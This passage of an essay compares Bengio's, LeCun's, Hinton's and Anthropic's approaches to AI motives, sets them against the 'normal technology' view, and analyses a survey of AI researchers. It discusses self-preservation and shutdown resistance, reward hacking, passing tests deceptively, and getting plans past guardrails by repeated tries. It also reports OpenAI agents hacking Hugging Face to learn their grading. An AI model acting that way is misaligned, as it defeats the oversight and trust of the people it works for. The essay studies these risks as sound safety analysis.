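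Assessors also need to examine what the training data implies about the assistant's character. Suppose a company wants its assistant to keep its instructions confidential. Training it to say that it has no instructions teaches it to lie, but training it to say that it can't disclose them does not. Both replies keep the instructions confidential, so a test of confidentiality alone would not distinguish them.

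An assessor who reads only the assistant's words may also miss a hostile motive. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a resentful or ambitious thought might never appear in the text. Lu and colleagues found that emotional conversations can make a model drift from its usual character, so an assessor needs to examine an assistant again after a long and difficult exchange, even if it seemed well adjusted in its first reply.

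## The dispute over building AI to resemble people

Marks and colleagues describe an assistant's resemblance to people mainly as a result of its training text. Developers can also choose to strengthen, redirect or try to remove that resemblance. Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, disagree about which of these to do, and Anthropic has taken a different approach from all three with Claude.

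### Bengio's case against human-like agency

AI researchers have long modeled their work on human intelligence, including the capacity to pursue goals. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio says he did the same, and asks whether it is still wise to imitate people, with their moral weaknesses and ability to deceive, as machines start to match or surpass them. He set up the nonprofit LawZero to develop an alternative.

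Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a network that learns from human text may learn to imitate human drives, including the drive to stay alive. They add that reinforcement learning can produce the same drive through instrumental convergence. Even ordinary human self-preservation, without cruelty or strange values, would be dangerous, they argue, in a machine that can run many copies of itself and pass information between them much faster than people can talk.

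Bengio and colleagues expect that some people will also add the drive on purpose. A few would like AI to replace humanity, and others may want a companion that seems more human. Once a system has the drive, it may act before it is sure of winning. If it knows that its developers are about to replace it with a new version, it may prefer even a plan with poor odds to doing nothing.

The same paper likens superintelligent agents to an invasive species, so Bengio finds cause for alarm in the alien framing as well as the human-like one. A predator that hunts its prey to extinction will starve, but an invader that takes over a native species' niche doesn't need the natives. Developers are designing AI to do the work people do, which puts it in our niche, and any bargain with a self-preserving AI might last only as long as it needed us. The comparison explains why a drive for self-preservation would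 matter, but it isn't evidence that machines will have one, since an invasive species gets its drives from evolution.

### How Scientist AI separates prediction from goals

Bengio's alternative is called Scientist AI. In LawZero's non-technical overview, *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) say that agency depends on intelligence, goals and affordances (the actions open to a system). They want to build a highly intelligent system with few affordances and as little goal-directedness as possible. Its core is an estimator, which gives the probability that a statement is true. Like a weather model, it should make predictions without preferring one outcome to another.

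The first step is to rewrite the training data so that it records who said what. "The Earth is flat" becomes a statement that a certain person wrote those words at a certain time. Flooding the internet with such claims would make an ordinary language model more likely to repeat them, but the estimator should only learn more about the people who make them. The change should also affect what the estimator learns from writing that expresses human drives. When the training data includes a prisoner's plea for his life, a language model learns how to continue the plea, while the estimator has to explain why the prisoner wrote it.

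Part of the explanation is whether the claim is true, and the system has to estimate the probability that it is. Suppose a bridge has an even chance of being safe, and the builder's engineer reports that it is safe. The engineer would write this about a safe bridge 95 per cent of the time, and about an unsafe one 60 per cent of the time, because the builder wants approval. By Bayes' rule, the report raises the probability that the bridge is safe only to 61 per cent. The same report would raise it to 90 per cent if it came from an inspector who would write it just as often about a safe bridge but only 10 per cent of the time about an unsafe one. A system that imitated either author would just say that the bridge was safe.

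LawZero also requires that training never reward the estimator for what happens after it gives an answer. A public forecaster rewarded for being right about bank failures could improve its record by predicting a failure that its own forecast would cause, and so learn to influence the world. To avoid this, trainers ask how probable an event would be if the estimator gave one answer or another, and they don't reward it for bringing the event about. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions is an open problem.

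An estimator can't produce new hypotheses, so a second component, the generator, proposes them. LawZero doesn't need the generator to be trustworthy, because the estimator checks its output. The estimator can also check other companies' agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocking the action if the risk is too high. In the formal version, it compares the odds of harm if the system acts with the odds if it does nothing. If the probability of harm is 1 per cent without the action and 5 per cent with it, the odds rise about fivefold, and the designers must decide whether to allow that increase.

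### What LawZero's safety case proves

In January 2026 Bengio told Fortune (2026) that he was "very confident" that people could build AI without hidden goals. The mathematics came out that summer. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, prove that, under stated conditions,

P(training yields a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

To define R, they sort all possible predictors into bands by how well each meets the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training begins, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If one predictor in a trillion is dangerous and training makes such predictors at most a thousand times more common, the chance of getting one is at most one in a billion. If training could make them a trillion times more common, the formula would provide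 no guarantee of safety.

The argument that R is tiny depends on the kind of harm involved. Suppose a harmful plan succeeds only if the estimator wrongly approves 20 separate steps, and each mistake has an independent 1 in 10 chance of happening. The chance of all 20 mistakes is 1 in 100 billion billion, so an estimator that regularly let such plans through would almost have to be aiming at that result. But mistakes can also have a common cause. If the estimator's data never revealed a certain hazard, it might honestly approve all 20 steps. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes that come from a lack of data or computing power, and measure safety against what the data can show rather than against the truth.

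The case for a small C is weaker. Almost no network with random connections plays good chess, but training finds the rare ones that do because it rewards winning. Bengio and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that nothing in their method rewards harm, so training would not favour harmful predictors. A sceptic could suggest that predicting human schemers well requires machinery for scheming, which might start to serve goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues answer that such a planner would have to show up in the system's written explanations or make predictions that the training objective penalises, but they concede that beliefs the network can't put into words might escape this check.

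Much of the system also remains to be built. Bengio and colleagues specify what rewriting the training data must achieve but do not give a finished procedure for doing it. When Wiblin interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2026, LawZero had raised about $35 million. A model on the scale of the leading companies' would cost billions. Critics doubt that the guarantees would hold in practice and fear that the system would arrive too late.

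Customers also want agents, and Bengio told Wiblin that an honest predictor could be made into one. A program would use it to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal while keeping people safe, and then choose an action based on those estimates. But if such a program ran Russell's coffee robot and considered only the chance of getting the coffee, honest predictions would lead it to disable the off switch. Although the predictor has no goal of surviving, the combined system would resist shutdown unless the safety condition ruled that out. The 2026 proof covers the predictor and leaves the safety of such agents to further work.

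Bengio's design relies on the assumption that a predictor can understand goals of every kind without acquiring any. Testers could check this by asking the predictor about the same risky action in pairs of cases that differ only in whether its answer would lead developers to retrain it. Errors caused by ignorance should be similar in both cases. If the predictor regularly gave lower risk estimates when they would prevent retraining, it would have acquired a goal, and the assumption would be false for that predictor.

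### LeCun's built-in costs

LeCun also thinks that language models are a bad foundation for safe AI. In lecture slides, LeCun (2024) calls them uncontrollable and says that nobody can make them reliably factual or non-toxic. He argues that their errors accumulate. If each token has probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1 per cent per token, the probability of a correct answer is 37 per cent for 100 tokens and 0.004 per cent for 1,000.

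The calculation assumes that the model can never recover from a wrong step. Models now check and correct their own work and complete tasks that run to many thousands of tokens, so the calculation is a weak argument about what models can do. LeCun's complaint about control doesn't depend on the calculation, because a language model has no separate part where an engineer can write down what it should pursue.

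LeCun wants to build AI systems that act on objectives. His slides for *A Path to AI* (LeCun, 2017) showed an agent whose objective was partly hard-wired and partly trainable. He developed the idea in a 2022 paper, "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence", and in *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2023) he presented such systems as "steerable and safe". Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes the parts. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and an actor module proposes a series of actions. A world model predicts the results, and a cost module uses the prediction to calculate a single number representing the agent's discomfort. The actor revises its plan to minimize this number, takes the first action and repeats the process. Another module adjusts the system for the task, and a sixth keeps a short-term memory.

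The cost module has two parts. The intrinsic cost, which training can't alter, measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the robot or a breach of a coded rule. The critic learns to predict future intrinsic cost, so that a robot can avoid touching a hot stove.

LeCun's list of possible intrinsic costs closely resembles human drives and feelings. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023) collects the relevant passages, which mention pain, hunger, curiosity, pleasure in human company and praise, and distress at human pain. LeCun compares the intrinsic cost module to the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion, and concludes that such machines will inevitably have the equivalent of emotions. He still holds his 2019 view of domination, since ThePrint quotes him as saying that machines will want to dominate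 only if people hard-wire that desire into them. But he now proposes to hard-wire several other drives that evolution gave to animals.

### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes argues that some of these drives would work against human control. Suppose a robot assigns a penalty of 10 to running out of power and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its owner will refuse to recharge it. Asking permission then carries an expected penalty of 1, while secretly plugging itself into the mains carries none. A penalty for causing human pain makes no difference, because nobody is hurt. Byrnes thinks removing hunger from the list would not be enough, because the robot may need curiosity to learn, and even a wish to design better solar cells gives it a reason to want power and resources.

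Treating the robot kindly would not solve the problem either. Byrnes says that people who feel hunger and pain can still be excellent colleagues because they also have other motives, such as friendship and respect for norms. A sociopath with the same hunger may return kindness only while doing so benefits them. The robot would need to value people for their own sake, and Byrnes says that nobody knows what code in the cost module would make it do so.

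LeCun's paper describes this in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess at the details. He imagines that people watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame for whether humans nearby are joyful, in pain or praising the robot. Engineers then train a network to reproduce the scores and freeze it inside the cost module. The robot could get excellent scores by strapping people into beds and giving them heroin until they thanked it. It might also discover that films with a certain odd texture cause the network to register great human joy, and try to watch them forever. The critic can make similar errors about plans unlike any it has encountered. These errors are especially likely to matter because the actor searches for the plan with the best score, which may be a plan that has been scored wrongly.

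One reader objected that LeCun's cost module would receive the world model's internal description of a scene rather than raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might make one of the errors less severe but thought it would make scoring harder. A person could be physically comfortable and deeply distressed, and human scorers would have to work out which of these facts the machine's internal description represented. Engineers could now use a language model as the scorer, but the actor would still search for plans that the language model overrates.

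Byrnes has criticised only one way of completing LeCun's sketch, so he has not shown that every way would fail. He accepts that kind people are evidence that a brain-like machine could be kind, but adds that kindness might depend on growing up with a human body in a human community. His stronger point is that if engineers solve every other part of the design first, they will know how to build capable, selfish agents before they know how to build kind ones.

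LeCun's 2022 design is also in tension with his position in 2019, when he relied on people being able to correct a bad objective and wanted part of it to be trainable for that reason. The design's critic is trainable, but it only learns to predict the intrinsic cost, which LeCun says must be closed to outside modification so that the agent's behaviour doesn't drift. Engineers could replace the intrinsic cost module in the next version of the machine, but they could not easily correct a mistake in one already running.

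LeCun assumes that a machine's motives will stay in the component where engineers put them, and that engineers can describe good conduct well enough for a planner to pursue it. Researchers could run a first test on a small robot by giving its actor more and more time to search for plans and asking people to judge the results without seeing the scores. If the plans kept scoring better while people liked them less, the written costs would be failing in the way Byrnes predicts.

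### Where LeCun and Bengio part

LeCun and Bengio both reject the standard method of training AI to imitate human text and then training it on human approval. They doubt that later corrections can make the result safe, and both want a component that models the world separately from any goals. LeCun thinks an explicit goal is what makes a machine controllable, whereas Bengio thinks the model of the world is trustworthy only if no goal has influenced its training.

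In LeCun's architecture, as Meta AI describes it, engineers can send the cost signal back through the other modules for planning, reasoning or learning. If they used it to train the world model, the model might learn to predict low-cost outcomes instead of likely ones. LawZero, by contrast, forbids using any such signal to train its estimator.

The two designs look more alike once Bengio's predictor becomes part of an agent. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss a similar combination, in which a machine predicts the effects of actions and searches for those that produce a desired result. LeCun and Bengio still disagree about how to recognise a bad action. LeCun would build in fixed cost functions and rules, while Bengio would use an honest predictor to estimate how likely the action is to cause harm.

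Byrnes's point about search applies to Bengio's answer too. If a guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000, an agent that submits 50,000 different harmful plans will get about five through on average. LawZero's 2026 proof does not cover adversarial queries of this kind, so an operator would also have to investigate rejected plans and limit how often an agent can try again.

### Hinton's maternal instincts

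Hinton would make AI more like people in one respect, by giving it maternal instincts. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he argued that people will not be able to keep more intelligent machines subservient. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts to protect humanity* reports his alternative, in which people relate to AI as a child does to its mother. A baby is far less intelligent than its mother but still greatly influences what she does, because she cares about it. *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025) reports that he was still recommending this in December.

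According to Eastgate Software's summary of the speech, Hinton puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 to 20 per cent and expects powerful agents to develop subgoals of self-preservation and control. He therefore accepts the argument from instrumental convergence, but hopes that care for people will outweigh those subgoals. The same summary reports that Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer vision researcher, rejected the maternal model at the conference and called for human-centred AI. LeCun was more sympathetic and replied that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of LeCun's own long-standing idea of hard-wired objectives and guardrails.

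If so, Byrnes's objection also applies to the proposal. Evolution gave mothers a strong attachment to their children, but nobody can yet write that attachment as code, and a crude substitute could reward a machine for signs of contentment. Maternal care also differs from obedience. A good mother will take a dangerous toy away from a screaming child, and she doesn't let the child decide whether to replace her. In Yudkowsky's terms, Hinton's AI would be closer to a sovereign than to a corrigible system, so its idea of what is good for people would have to be very accurate.

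Hinton's analogy requires care that continues when the carer no longer needs anything in return. Researchers could test for this by giving an agent a person to look after and gradually removing its reasons to please that person, such as praise, access to tools or help with its task. If its care declined as these were removed, the agent would have been caring for the person only as a means to other ends. Researchers should also test how the agent responds when the person makes a choice it thinks unwise, since an agent could pass the first test and still override the person's choices.

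### Anthropic's written character

Anthropic keeps the kind of assistant that current methods produce and tries to give it a good character. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude, which describes Claude as a new kind of entity, neither a digital human nor the robot of science fiction, though deeply shaped by human culture. The constitution contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make weapons that could cause mass casualties, but it mostly explains what Anthropic values and why, and leaves Claude to use its judgement.

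Anthropic prefers explanations to narrow rules partly because a narrow rule can teach the wrong lesson. Suppose developers trained Claude always to recommend professional help when a conversation became emotional, even when this didn't help the user. Claude might come to see itself as the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the user. Marks and colleagues use the same inference from behavior to character to explain emergent misalignment.

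The constitution is more cautious about control than Hinton is. Claude may disagree with the people responsible for it and refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but it may not lie to them, sabotage their work or try to escape shutdown. Anthropic currently ranks these restrictions above Claude's other ethical commitments, because training might have given Claude bad values without anyone, including Claude, noticing. The result is a compromise between a machine with values of its own and a corrigible one. Carlsmith's worry about corrigible systems applies here, since a capable agent may find a way to pursue its values without breaking any of the listed restrictions.

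Bengio's objection is more fundamental, because he blames hidden goals on training AI to imitate people and earn their approval. In LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), he complains that developers train most AI "to act like us, to imitate, to please". Claude still learns in both ways, and a model that recognises a test could display the right character only during tests. Anthropic can reply that it can measure its method on a working assistant. The results so far are mixed, since Kutasov and colleagues reported broad improvements and Lindsey often saw only narrow ones.

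Anthropic is betting that a network can learn one character from the description in its constitution and keep it in situations the constitution never mentions. To test this, researchers could train two copies of a model identically except for one value in the constitution, such as how readily to report a mistake that nobody else has noticed. They could then give both copies long tasks in which reporting such a mistake meant missing a deadline, with no sign of a test. If the copies described their values differently in conversation but behaved alike at work, the change to the constitution would have affected little besides how the assistant talks about itself.

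## The view that AI is neither a human-like nor an alien mind

Anthropic, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton disagree about which motives, if any, a machine should have. Other writers regard AI as a technology that people and institutions use, and they think this debate mistakenly treats it as a creature, whether human-like or alien. They don't agree on what AI resembles instead, or on how dangerous it is.

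### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the best-known version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Their premise is that AI is a tool. They reject treating it like a separate species, and they don't think viewing it as a humanlike intelligence is accurate or useful for understanding its effects on society. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that it doesn't mean predictable either.

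Technologies of this kind change society slowly because companies have to turn a new ability into products, people have to adopt them, and organisations have to rearrange their work around them. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, gives the example of factory owners who replaced their steam engines with electric generators and found that this didn't work. They took 40 years to learn that electricity could carry power anywhere in the building, which let them lay out the whole factory around the assembly line.

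The conclusion about risk depends on this gradual adoption. A system has to perform well on less important decisions before an organisation lets it make important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot whose owner asks it to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, people would switch it off and redesign it, so a machine that took orders this literally would never gain control of the world's resources.

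This is a good argument about blunders. Suppose a system with a dangerous fault has to pass five trials, each with a 70 per cent chance of exposing the fault. It will pass all five only about once in 400 attempts. But this calculation assumes that the trials are independent, and a system that behaves well whenever it recognises a trial could pass every one. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. They point out that developers can examine the inside of a system, and that progress in AI also makes deception easier to detect. It is an open question whether detection improves faster than deception, and describing AI as normal doesn't settle it.

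Narayanan and Kapoor also describe catastrophic misalignment as speculative, meaning that the danger may turn out to have been zero all along. The same was true of the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. By contrast, nobody could discover that the danger of nuclear war had always been zero. A speculative risk can still deserve urgent attention, as a 2 per cent chance of an asteroid strike does.

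In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that slow adoption offers no protection against people who want to do harm, because an attacker doesn't need to reorganise a company before using a new tool. For such cases they rely on resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They propose using AI to find weaknesses in the computer systems of hospitals, schools and power grids, and tightening the screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar materials. They expect the same defences to help against a misaligned AI. If so, the reassurance comes from these defences, which need funding, and only indirectly from AI being a tool.

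### AI as a cultural and social technology

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues compare AI with institutions. They see a large model primarily as a way for people to use information that others have accumulated, rather than as an intelligent agent. Two of them, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, developed the idea in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). They call it a category error to see these models as self-motivated agents in the making, and liken them to libraries, languages, markets and bureaucracies.

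According to Farrell and Shalizi, prices, census categories and language models all make a complicated world manageable by simplifying it. A buyer can learn something about supply from a price without knowing about any particular farm or factory. A census category stands for thousands of different households. A language model compresses an enormous body of writing and connects its users with the people who wrote it, although the users seem to be dealing only with a machine.

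Farrell and Shalizi think the danger lies in what a simplification leaves out and who gains from it. For example, grain traders in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers no longer had to inspect it. The owners of the grain elevators then mixed just enough good grain into poor grain to reach a more profitable grade. The farmers who had sold them the grain felt cheated but struggled to explain how. Language models could cause similar grievances, because training makes a statistical model good on average at the expense of unusual cases. An official who relies on a model's summary of letters from the public may never see the one letter that reports a new problem.

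On this account, AI can lack a mind and still be dangerous. Farrell and Shalizi hold that markets and bureaucracies have nothing one could reasonably call intentions. They also cite the famine in Maoist China, where provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. The officials had minds, but the famine could happen without any of them wanting it. Farrell and Shalizi therefore expect serious trouble from AI, and reject only the story in which a superintelligent machine acquires interests of its own.

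Farrell and Shalizi's description fits a pre-trained network better than an agent. They treat the later stages of training as processing that makes a model's replies seem more natural and lets it carry out more complex tasks, which understates what reinforcement learning can add. A model in training can try sixteen ways of completing a task and keep the habits that worked, which a library doesn't do. They could rightly reply that a government department also carries out plans, but this makes the comparison less reassuring, since departments can pursue a target long after it has stopped doing any good.

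### Mitchell on metaphors

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued in *Science* in 2024 that the metaphors people choose for AI influence research and policy. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay contains two examples. People who compare AI to nuclear weapons expect countries to race one another. For accidents with civilian AI, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer the comparison with nuclear power, which did not lead to such a race because each country felt the effects of its own poor safety. In the second example, people who think of a model as a sensible colleague may let it decide which requests are harmful. To judge well, the model would need a lot of private information about its users, but giving it that information would break the basic computer security rule that each part of a system should have only the access it needs.

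Mitchell applied this scepticism to AI's supposed survival instinct in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). Mitchell denies that intelligence works the way instrumental convergence assumes, because someone who goes to get a cup of coffee doesn't first gather all the world's resources to prevent interference. But expecting the same restraint from a machine that values only coffee uses a human as the model for the machine, which this group of writers warns against.

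Mitchell also mentions the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang's suggestion that large corporations are what really pursue one goal regardless of the consequences. She thinks people have modelled their fantasies about AI on them. This may well explain where the fear comes from, but it also gives people who fear AI an example, because a corporation has no single mind and can still resist attempts to restrain it. Russell used fossil-fuel companies to make the same point against LeCun.

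Mitchell's main worries about AI are fake information and misplaced trust, but she also warns that a system with access to someone's bank account could have catastrophic effects even if it was only playing a role.

### Boudry on two kinds of goal

The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks that the word "goal" causes much of the confusion. In *What Does AI Want?*, he distinguishes the drives of evolved creatures, which persist from one situation to the next and serve a self that wants to go on living, from the targets of programs, which are narrow, depend on the task and have no self behind them. In his view, people who tell stories of AI takeover start with a program's targets and then treat them as a creature's drives without acknowledging the switch.

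Boudry uses deception as an example. A moth with misleading wing markings doesn't know that it is deceiving predators, but its genes spread if the deception works. A language model in use has no such stake in being believed, so Boudry says that it only appears to deceive. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo makes a similar argument in Quanta's article. He thinks that a machine would care about surviving only if it had a body, not necessarily a human-shaped one, that would fall apart unless the machine maintained it. A chatbot does not meet this condition, because nothing it writes affects whether it stays intact.

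Boudry infers that AI systems have no interest in power because they have no self. Russell's coffee robot is a counterexample, since it has no self and a very narrow goal, yet it disables its off switch. In an essay for the website Human Progress, Boudry responds that designers should make every goal conditional. The system should pursue a goal only while it is running and subject to further instructions, and any resistance to shutdown should reduce its reward to zero. This advice is sensible, but like the penalty for disabling the coffee robot's switch, it covers only the forms of resistance that designers foresee. Engineers have to make a system's goals conditional, because the lack of a self doesn't guarantee that they will be.

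Boudry's own exceptions support the same conclusion. He would ban the release of self-replicating agents, because a virus can do great damage without wanting to. He also concedes that a chatbot can slip into a role that works just like deception, and he wouldn't give today's agents unrestricted access to anyone's email or bank account.

### The intentional stance

Someone guarding a computer network needs to predict what an agent will do, whether or not it has a mind. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called one way of doing this the intentional stance. It involves assuming that the system is rational, working out what it ought to believe given its situation and want given its purpose, and predicting that it will do whatever best serves those wants. People do this when they play chess against a computer, because tracing its calculations would take too long.

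The method seems well suited to agents that plan and act for hours. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to learn how an evaluation was grading them. An observer who assumed that the agents wanted high scores would have had a reason to watch for attempts to access the grading criteria, while one who knew only that a language model compresses human writing would not. Explaining an incident afterwards is easier than forecasting it, but even the explanation is hard to give without mentioning a goal.

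Séb Krier of Google objected to the AI Futures Project's picture of AI as a single entity with its own drives. The group, which publishes scenarios of AI development, replied that people inside the leading companies routinely talk about the motivations of AI systems because it is useful and predictive. Boudry thinks this reply misses Krier's point, because the usefulness of such language doesn't show that any one system has goals coherent enough to make it a unified agent.

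Boudry accepts the intentional stance as an aid to prediction but warns against taking it literally. Assuming that a chess program "wants" to win helps predict its moves, but the program won't resist if someone unplugs it just before checkmate. Farrell and Shalizi raise a problem for prediction too, citing research in which language models increasingly become "hot messes" as they go on reasoning. The behavior of an incoherent system can't be predicted from a single goal.

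The chess example is weaker than it looks, because the stance involves beliefs as well as wants. A chess program represents only the board, and even a perfectly rational player who knew of nothing else would not try to avoid being unplugged. An agent that can read its operators' messages and run commands on their computers may know it could be unplugged and be able to do something about it. The point about incoherence is stronger, and it makes the dispute one that evidence can settle. If a goal inferred from an agent's behavior on one kind of task can also be used to predict its behavior on very different tasks, the agent is unified in the way that matters for risk. If those predictions fail, Krier and Boudry are right about that agent.

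Dennett would say that having a goal is little more than being predictable in this way, while Boudry thinks that a real goal needs a self with something at stake. An insurer or a security team doesn't need to settle that question. Economists predict what companies will do by assuming that companies want profits, and these predictions don't depend on whether a company has a self.

### After the agent incidents of 2026

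Kapoor and Narayanan's essay of September 2026 is the fullest response to the incidents from this group. Mitchell's interview and Farrell and Shalizi's essay date from the spring, before the attack on Hugging Face. Kapoor and Narayanan place themselves between security practitioners, who mostly blame the companies for skipping basic precautions, and AI safety researchers, who mostly see a failure of alignment. They say known control methods (security measures for AI agents) would have prevented the attack. They expect extra spending on control to achieve more than extra spending on alignment, and they want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

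In 2025 they wrote that keeping control of AI required no "drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs". They now say that control is not a solved problem and will keep pace with more capable agents only if companies and governments invest in it, including in research on better methods. They admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

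Most importantly, they admit that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while developers are building and evaluating a model. The paperclip argument relied on tests to expose bad behaviour before it could do damage, but the OpenAI agents did their damage during a test. The tool metaphor may have misled people here in the way Mitchell describes, since few people would think to protect the rest of the world from a tool while trying it out.

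Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the incidents support their belief in gradual change. Agents misbehaved publicly while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reacted fiercely. This is evidence that warnings can come early, but it includes only the incidents that people noticed. Any agent that hid its misbehavior well would be missing from it.

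Other writers have also treated AI minds and AI danger as separate questions. Archer and Suhendra's *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026) is subtitled "But they still pose risks." *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes alignment as only one part of a broad set of defences and calls for resilience to become central.

Narayanan accepts that the normal-technology view could fail under one condition, a sudden break with the past such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors. He isn't very worried about this, because he thinks the main obstacles lie outside the laboratory. A new medical treatment, for instance, may need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials, however clever its inventor is. Clinical trials are a strong reason to expect cures to arrive slowly, but they don't delay an AI agent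 that breaks into a computer.

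## Whether beliefs about machine minds explain who is worried

Narayanan and Kapoor treat AI as a tool, while many of the people they disagree with treat it as an agent with goals of its own. If this difference explains why some researchers are worried and others are not, a survey of them should show it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people who work on AI.

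### Tools and agents in Field's survey

Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about 10 per cent responded. The respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field had drawn the statements from objections AI researchers raised in 42 earlier interviews. Several mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The last three columns give each group's average rating.

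| Statement, shortened | Share agreeing | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare that we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
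| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

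Field found two clusters of beliefs. People with the "controllable tool" view thought that future AI would have no goals of its own, that its owners could always turn it off, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view expected future AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. These beliefs also varied with when respondents wanted AGI. Those who wanted it soon gave the statement that owners could always turn AI off an average rating of 3.4, while those who never wanted it gave the statement 1.8. Field concluded that some disagreements about safety come from different ideas of what AI is.

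Two of the five statements that define the clusters are opinions about risk, so it is unsurprising that they are related. Their links to the other three statements are more informative, but even these don't show whether someone imagines AI as human-like or alien. Someone could agree that self-preservation will emerge because they expect AI to copy the human fear of death or because they expect instrumental convergence.

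### Two gaps of very different sizes

Safety researchers and industry staff disagreed most about whether catastrophic risk is overstated. Safety researchers gave that statement an average rating of 1.57, while industry staff gave it 3.57. The two groups were much closer on whether self-preservation and control drives will emerge, with averages of 3.71 and 3.36. Even if each extra point of belief in such drives lowered a person's rating of the "overstated" statement by a full point, the 0.35-point difference over drives would account for less than a fifth of the 2-point difference over risk.

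The two groups differed by 1.42 points on whether people can always turn AI off, by 1.28 on whether existing methods can produce AGI, and by 1.07 on whether AGI is too far away to worry about. They therefore disagreed much more about how soon AI could become dangerous, and whether people could stop it, than about whether drives would emerge. An engineer can expect a sufficiently advanced machine to try to survive and still not worry, because they think such a machine is decades away or could be turned off.

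Beliefs about motives still matter somewhat, since the groups differed by 0.93 on whether future AI will be a tool without goals or drives. Oddly, they differed much less on whether drives will emerge. Industry staff averaged above the midpoint on both statements, although the two seem to contradict each other. They may have taken "future AIs" to mean the next few products and "sufficiently advanced AIs" to mean something much later, or they may not have had a settled view. If many answers were unsettled, the survey understates how much beliefs about drives matter.

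The groups were also tiny. Field reports that 9 per cent of respondents were safety researchers, which would be about ten people. But all nine of their averages are multiples of one-seventh, so probably only seven of them rated the statements. The industry averages similarly suggest 14 people. Given groups of that size and the spread of answers in the whole sample, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.9 to 3.1 points for the gap over risk and −0.6 to 1.3 for the gap over drives. The two groups clearly differed about risk, and they may also have differed about drives by much more than 0.35 points.

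Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey, and people with strong opinions about AI risk may have been more likely to reply. The correlations also don't show which belief came first, since someone already worried for another reason may find claims about self-preservation more plausible. A belief that explains little of the gap between two professions could still explain differences within each.

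### What larger surveys ask

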